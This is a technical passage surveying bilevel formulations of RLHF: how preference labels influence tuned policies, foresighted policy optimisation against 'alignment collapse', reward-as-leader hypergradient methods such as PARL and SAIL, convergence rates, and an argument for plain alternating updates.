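$$\hat\omega=\arg\min_\omega L_{\mathcal D}(\omega),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\hat\omega).$$

The policy depends on the reward model, but the reward model doesn't depend on the policy, so developers can solve the two problems in order.

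The chain rule shows how one preference label reaches the policy. Give comparison $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. By the influence function, the reward parameters change at the rate $(1-\sigma(m_i))H^{-1}\Delta_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss and $\Delta_i$ is the gradient of the winner's reward minus that of the loser's. The closed-form policy satisfies $\log\hat\pi=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta-\log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the policy's average of the derivative of $r/\beta$. Together these give

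$$\frac{d\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{1-\sigma(m_i)}{\beta}\Big[\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\hat\pi}\nabla r(x,y')\Big]^\top H^{-1}\Delta_i.$$

In the running example with $\beta=1$, switching one vote from A to B lowers the tuned policy's probability of writing A from 73.7% to 72.5%. The effect can be much larger for a close pair under a weak penalty. If a prompt has two equally common replies, 100 votes split evenly between them, and $\beta=0.1$, switching one vote lowers the policy's probability of writing the reply that lost the vote from 50% to 40%.

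A per-prompt shift in the rewards cancels in the bracket and in $\Delta_i$, so developers can choose any zero point for each prompt's rewards when the data are fixed.

Zeng and colleagues' tutorial also presents the derivation of DPO as a bilevel problem on fixed data. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward, and the upper level minimises the preference loss over rewards, with each margin written in terms of that policy. Substituting the closed-form policy turns the margins back into reward differences, so the upper-level loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the lower level does not affect which reward fits best.

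### The policy as leader

Developers who repeat the two stages collect new comparisons of the tuned policy's responses, so the policy influences the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader:

$$\max_\theta F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\omega^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \omega^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\omega\big[L(\theta,\omega)+\Omega(\omega)\big].$$

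In each compared pair, $y$ comes from the current policy and $y'$ from the reference policy. The regulariser $\Omega$ keeps the reward parameters from growing too large. The bilevel problem describes an idealised form of iterative RLHF, in which developers fully refit the reward model after every change to the policy, and each policy update takes into account how the refit will change the reward model. Real pipelines update the policy as if the reward model were fixed.

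The gradient of $F$ has two parts:

$$\nabla F=\nabla_\theta J+\Big(\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\omega J.$$

The first is the usual policy gradient. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering gradient, is the effect of the policy on the next reward model. To find it, differentiate the condition that the reward model's loss has zero gradient at $\omega^*$. The policy enters that loss only through the probability of each response, so

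$$\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}\Big[I(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\Big],\qquad I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\nabla_\omega\ell_\omega(x,y,y').$$

$I$ is the influence function of response $y$, averaged over its possible opponents. Both parts of the gradient now have the same form, and adding them shows that the leader in effect maximises a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\omega^*}(x,y)+\bar g^\top I(x,y),\qquad \bar g=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\nabla_\omega r_\omega(x,y).$$

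The extra term is how much the policy's average score would change if the policy generated $y$ slightly more often and the developers then refitted the reward model. It tends to be negative for a response that the current reward model overrates, because refitting on human judgements of that response will lower its score.

### Alignment collapse and the proposed correction

Ordinary iterative training omits the second term. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure that can follow "alignment collapse". The reward model overrates some responses, and the policy shifts towards them. The next comparisons mostly cover similar responses, so refitting may correct the reward model's errors there but leave errors elsewhere. By then the policy has moved and can exploit the remaining errors. Each refit lags behind the policy, which settles on low-quality responses with high scores.

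Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing term to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. Calculating it exactly requires inverting the Hessian, so they make three approximations. They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the response itself, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of fully refitted ones. For comparisons, the correction becomes

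$$-\delta\,\nabla_\omega r(x,y)^\top\,\nabla_\omega m(x,y,y'),$$

where $m$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$ and $\delta$ is the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ minus the true one.

Because the true probability is unknown in practice, a second version, called lookahead, estimates $\delta$ from the last update to the reward model. If the margin of $y$ has just fallen, the method treats $y$ as overrated. It divides the fall by the squared length of the margin's gradient to estimate the error.

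In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the true utility had a peak that a linear reward model could not represent. The standard method drifted into irrelevant dimensions and lost utility, while FPO came close to the peak. A second simulation used ten dimensions and a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The standard method stopped short of the peak, while FPO reached it. In both simulations, FPO had access to the true utility, which a developer would not have.

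Further tests in the second setting found simpler remedies. With 256 units per layer, the reward model could represent the utility much better, and collapse largely disappeared even without FPO. Keeping all past data instead of only the latest 50 samples also let the standard method approach the best utility. Raising the limit from 1 sample to 500 did not help consistently.

### The language model experiment

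The experiment then tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 iterations. In each one, the policy wrote eight short candidate responses to a prompt from UltraFeedback, the method under test picked one, and the policy learned to imitate it. The reward model was a DeBERTa network with only its final layer trained. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences in place of people. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the tuned models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

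| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The first result is large, but the comparison is uneven because this version of FPO consulted the simulated annotator about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas the standard method received a label only for the candidate it had already chosen. A developer who could collect those extra judgements might simply pick the candidate that annotators liked best.

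The simulated preferences also make the result hard to interpret. The "true utility" of a response was based on the average probability per token that the frozen Llama gave it, and the policy started from the same model. Using this utility to correct the score therefore favours text to which the original model assigns high probability, much as a KL penalty does. The gain on TruthfulQA may come partly from the policy staying closer to that model. None of the comparisons included the untuned model, so they don't show whether any of the three methods improved on it.

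The lookahead result is more relevant to practice because this version needs no extra labels, but its advantage is small. It scored 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run. The estimate of $\delta$ worked as intended, with the right sign for about 93% of candidates, and the correction changed the choice of candidate in 45% of iterations. General knowledge was unaffected, with all three models scoring about 49% on the MMLU benchmark.

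### How the choice of zero changes the leader's problem

Gauthier and colleagues develop their theory first for a reward model trained on ratings, then extend it to comparisons. With ratings, there is a strong argument for foresight. Suppose the reward model includes an adjustable constant and developers fit it by least squares without regularisation. The average error on the policy's responses is then zero, so the average fitted reward equals the average true utility $U$:

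$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_{\omega^*(\theta)}]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[U],\qquad F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[U]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A policy that accounts for the refit therefore maximises the true objective even if the reward model is very crude. In the extreme case, a reward model that gives every response the same score $c$ provides no ordinary policy gradient. The steering term for a response is then $U-c$, so the effective reward is $c+(U-c)=U$.

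This argument fails for comparisons, because the adjustable constant cancels from every margin. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore lacks the unique minimum that the derivation of $d\omega^*/d\theta$ needs, and a normalisation or a regulariser has to select one of the equivalent rewards. This choice was harmless with fixed data, but when the policy leads, it can change which policy is best, because the selected constant may depend on the policy.

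Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and after each refit the developers centre the rewards so that their average under the current policy is zero. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the follower returns

$$r_\theta(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\,r^*(x,y').$$

The normalised reward has an average of zero under $\pi_\theta$ for every policy. The leader's objective therefore reduces to the KL penalty, and the optimal policy is the reference policy. The ordinary policy gradient still points towards better responses, but the steering term exactly cancels its reward part, because any improvement in the policy raises the average that the next normalisation subtracts.

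Other conventions have milder effects. Let $g$ be the tuned policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's. The table applies four conventions to the running example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives each reply probability $1/3$.

| What the developers set to zero | Reward part of the leader's objective | Best policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's average | $g$ | 74%, 18%, 8% |
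| Reward of reply C | $g$ plus a constant | 74%, 18%, 8% |
| Average over both policies' responses | $g/2$ | 55%, 27%, 18% |
| Current policy's average | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The third row is a realistic case. Suppose developers add a small penalty on the squared rewards of both responses in each training pair, only to keep scores near zero. Shifting all the rewards by a constant changes only the penalty, so the minimum requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=0$. The tuned policy's average reward is then $g/2$, which has the same effect on the leader as doubling $\beta$.

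The paper's extension to comparisons does not address this. It keeps the raw score $r_\omega(x,y)$ in the leader's objective and assumes that the regularised loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount). Strong convexity guarantees a unique follower, but the level of the rewards then depends on $\Omega$. If every response has its own free score and $\Omega$ is a ridge penalty on those scores, they sum to zero whatever the policy, and the problem doesn't arise when the reference policy is uniform. In a network that shares parameters between responses, the level depends on the weights and can change when the policy does. The assumption also failed when the researchers checked it on the small network, where the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was negative at all 81 points they examined.

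The approximate correction has a related problem because it multiplies the gradient of a raw score by the gradient of a margin. If a reward has a single feature, equal to 1 for $y$ and 0 for $y'$, both gradients are 1 and the correction is $-\delta$. Subtracting 2 from the feature of every response leaves all the margins, and therefore the predicted preferences, unchanged, but the gradient of the raw score becomes −1 and the correction becomes $+\delta$. This sign reversal could matter in the Llama experiment, where only a linear final layer changed.

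Both problems disappear if the leader's objective uses the average margin over the reference policy instead of the raw score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r_\omega(x,y)-r_\omega(x,y')\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Every per-prompt shift cancels, and the corresponding approximate correction is $-\delta\,\|\nabla_\omega m\|^2$. This margin-based version still lacks the guarantee that ratings provide, because the average fitted margin may differ from the average true margin if the reward model is too crude.

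### The reward as leader

Other researchers reverse the order. They choose the reward model so that it predicts preferences well on the responses that the resulting policy writes:

$$\min_\omega G(\omega)=L\big(\theta^*(\omega),\omega\big),\qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\omega).$$

Both responses in each pair now come from the tuned policy. This describes an idealised form of online alignment, in which people keep comparing the current policy's responses while developers adjust the reward. The aim is to keep the reward model accurate on the responses that tuning favours. PARL, an algorithm published in 2024 by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, was among the first to treat RLHF this way.

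The gradient of $G$, called the hypergradient, includes the effect of the reward on the policy:

$$\nabla G=\nabla_\omega L-\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}J\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\nabla_\theta L.$$

PARL calculates the second term from second derivatives. For a policy with a billion parameters, the matrix to invert has $10^{18}$ entries.

If the policy can take its closed form, the inverse is unnecessary. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use this idea for general sequential tasks. For single responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it gives

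$$\nabla G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\omega\ell\big]+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(\nabla r(x,y_k)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\nabla r(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed term in the sum is the same as in the fixed-data case. If the policy network cannot represent the closed-form policy exactly, the result is approximate, and the error depends on how closely the network can match that policy.

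The first term improves the reward model's predictions on the current pairs. The second shifts the policy towards pairs with a low loss. Even perfect predictions leave a loss equal to the entropy of people's choices. This entropy is constant when the data are fixed, but here it depends on which pairs the policy generates. As an unwelcome side effect, the leader can lower its loss by choosing a reward whose policy generates pairs where people's choices are easy to predict.

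Suppose the professor's email had only two possible replies, A and C, and 90% of people prefer A, so the true margin is 2.20. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that writes both equally often, tuning on the true margin produces A 90% of the time. Most pairs then consist of two copies of A. Annotators can only choose between identical replies at random, so the average loss is 0.627. A margin of 1.1 produces A only 75% of the time, which gives more pairs of A against C and lowers the loss to 0.582, about the lowest possible. The leader therefore chooses about half the true margin, even with unlimited data and a correct Bradley-Terry model.

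Discarding pairs of identical replies would solve the problem here, but not in general, because with three or more replies some pairs are still easier to predict than others. Convergence to a minimum of $G$ therefore does not guarantee recovery of the true reward.

### Penalty methods and SAIL

Penalty methods approximate the hypergradient without second derivatives. They let the policy fall slightly short of the best one and charge the leader for the shortfall:

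$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\;L(\theta,\omega)+\frac1w\Big[\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\omega)-J(\theta,\omega)\Big].$$

As $w$ approaches zero, the charge forces the policy towards its optimum. For a given reward, let $\theta^*$ maximise $J$ and let $\theta_w$ maximise $J-wL$. The gradient with respect to the reward is then

$$\nabla_\omega L(\theta_w,\omega)+\frac1w\Big[\nabla_\omega J(\theta^*,\omega)-\nabla_\omega J(\theta_w,\omega)\Big].$$

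Each term in the bracket is the average gradient of the reward over one policy's responses. To first order, $\theta_w-\theta^*=w[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J]^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, and substituting this gives back the hypergradient, so the method is in effect a finite-difference calculation. A smaller $w$ reduces the approximation error but amplifies sampling noise, because the method divides the difference between two noisy averages by $w$. The method also requires developers to train two policies.

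In 2024, Han Shen, Zhuoran Yang and Tianyi Chen published a penalty method for RLHF that solves the inner problem almost completely before each change to the reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this nested loop by updating the reward, both policies and two estimates of future reward together. The reward takes the smallest steps so that the policies can keep up with it.

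SAIL, which Mucong Ding and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes the lower level altogether. As in DPO, the closed-form policy lets us write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a per-prompt shift that cancels. Choosing the reward is then the same as choosing the policy:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

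The notation $(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the policy generates both responses and an annotator then picks the winner. The loss differs from the DPO loss only in the source of the pairs, but this difference adds a term to the gradient, because changing $\theta$ also changes which pairs the annotator sees. Dropping that term gives online DPO. SAIL keeps it and therefore minimises the same objective as the bilevel problem, and in the example with A and C it also converges to a margin of 1.1.

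Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) extend this one-level problem from pairs to rankings that may contain errors in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They combine the ordinary loss with the loss under the worst possible ranking, which they find just by sorting the responses from lowest to highest current score.

### When the follower is not unique

When the reward is the upper-level variable, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the objective, because the tuned policy and the preference loss both depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. A positive KL penalty also makes the optimal policy unique for a given reward.

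The policy's parameters can have the same ambiguity. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues analyse a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action in each state, and they assume that the Hessian of $J$ is invertible. But adding a constant to all the parameters for one state leaves the policy unchanged, so $J$ is flat in that direction and its Hessian is never invertible. Fixing one parameter per state at zero would remove these flat directions, but a large network can represent the same policy in many other ways.

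Without a KL or entropy term, even the optimal policy may not be unique. If A and B have equal rewards, a policy that always writes A is as good as one that always writes B or mixes the two, but the preference loss on their responses can differ. The leader's objective is then not well defined until we specify which optimal policy the follower returns. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues select the one with the greatest entropy, and they prove that the regularised solution approaches it as the entropy weight falls to zero.

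Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, redefine the leader's objective as the expected loss of whatever policy a fixed training algorithm returns, which removes the need for a unique optimum. To differentiate this objective without tracing every training step, they replace each reward with a random signal that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, for instance, the algorithm receives a reward of 1 as +4 with probability 62.5% and as −4 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through known probabilities, whose derivatives are easy to calculate. However, the answer now depends on the training algorithm as well as on people's preferences, and the random signals add a lot of noise.

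### Assumptions, rates and tests

The next table compares algorithms that place the reward at the upper level, along with the one-level version by Wu and colleagues. The rates omit logarithmic factors. They describe convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best solution. The papers do not all define the error $\varepsilon$ in exactly the same way, so small differences between the rates are not informative.

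| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Samples for error ε | Extra data needed to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Unique best policy; uses second derivatives | Only iterations counted, $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Not available |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, original problem | Finite states and actions; invertible Hessian; no flat regions away from the optimum | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times as much |
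| The same, with a fixed entropy term | As above | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times as much |
| Saxena and colleagues | Entropy term; policy class close to the closed form | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | A policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times as much |
| Wu and colleagues | Finite set of responses; log-linear policy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as much |

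The slowest rates are for the hardest problems. Without the entropy term, the follower loses the curvature that makes it stable, and Saxena and Aggarwal also handle constraints, such as a limit on the harm of responses. Preference tuning with a KL penalty is closer to the easier cases. None of these rates gives the number of human labels a large language model would need.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues report two small tests. The first places a goal on a 10-by-10 grid, where the true bilevel objective is easy to calculate, and their algorithm did better than the alternatives. The second trains a language model to write cheerful tweets. The language model and reward model each had four layers, and the preferences came from a rule-based sentiment scorer. Their algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard RLHF or alternating updates. However, they set the regularisation weight to zero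 in this test, so the faster rate for a fixed entropy term doesn't apply. The standard RLHF baseline also fitted its reward only once, before tuning, and never collected new comparisons.

The Llama-3.2-1B experiment is larger, but it tests the other structure, in which the policy leads, and its reward model has only one trainable layer. These two experiments therefore can't show which order is better.

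### The case for alternating updates

Most developers who collect new comparisons simply alternate between the two stages, and neither stage anticipates the other. If the process settles down, it does so where

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)=0.$$

These conditions are the same whichever model we call the leader. The two bilevel problems differ because each adds its own extra term.

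Alternating has the advantage that the reward's zero point doesn't matter. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the ordinary policy gradient unchanged. Developers can therefore centre the rewards however they like, including by subtracting their mean under the current policy.

Alternating also has the correct solution when Bradley-Terry holds, the network can represent the true reward and the comparisons connect all the responses, because the fitted margins are then correct whichever pairs the policy writes. The policy therefore has no influence on the next reward model's margins, and foresight brings no benefit. In the example with A and C, alternating settles on the true margin of 2.20, while the full hypergradient leads to 1.1. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues are right that alternating can stop short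 of the minimum of $G$, but here that minimum gives the wrong margin.

For demonstrations, alternating even follows the exact gradient. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes a bilevel problem in which the reward leads and its best policy should make an expert's answers as probable as possible. The gradient is

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\text{expert}}\Big[\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\nabla r(x,y')\Big].$$

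Each step raises the rewards of the expert's answers, lowers those of the policy's answers, and then tunes the policy again. The update needs no further correction because the expert's answers do not depend on the policy.

The argument for foresight is strongest when the reward model is too limited to be accurate everywhere. The policy then determines where the reward model is accurate, and alternating updates can fail in the way Gauthier and colleagues describe. Preferences that no single reward can express cause a similar problem, because the fitted ranking of responses can change whenever the policy generates different pairs. A larger reward model or a complete record of past comparisons may still be a simpler remedy, as it was in their simulation, although neither would help with cyclic preferences. A convincing case for the lookahead correction would require comparing it with alternating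 updates that use all past data and the same number of human labels, with a reward model whose layers are all trainable.
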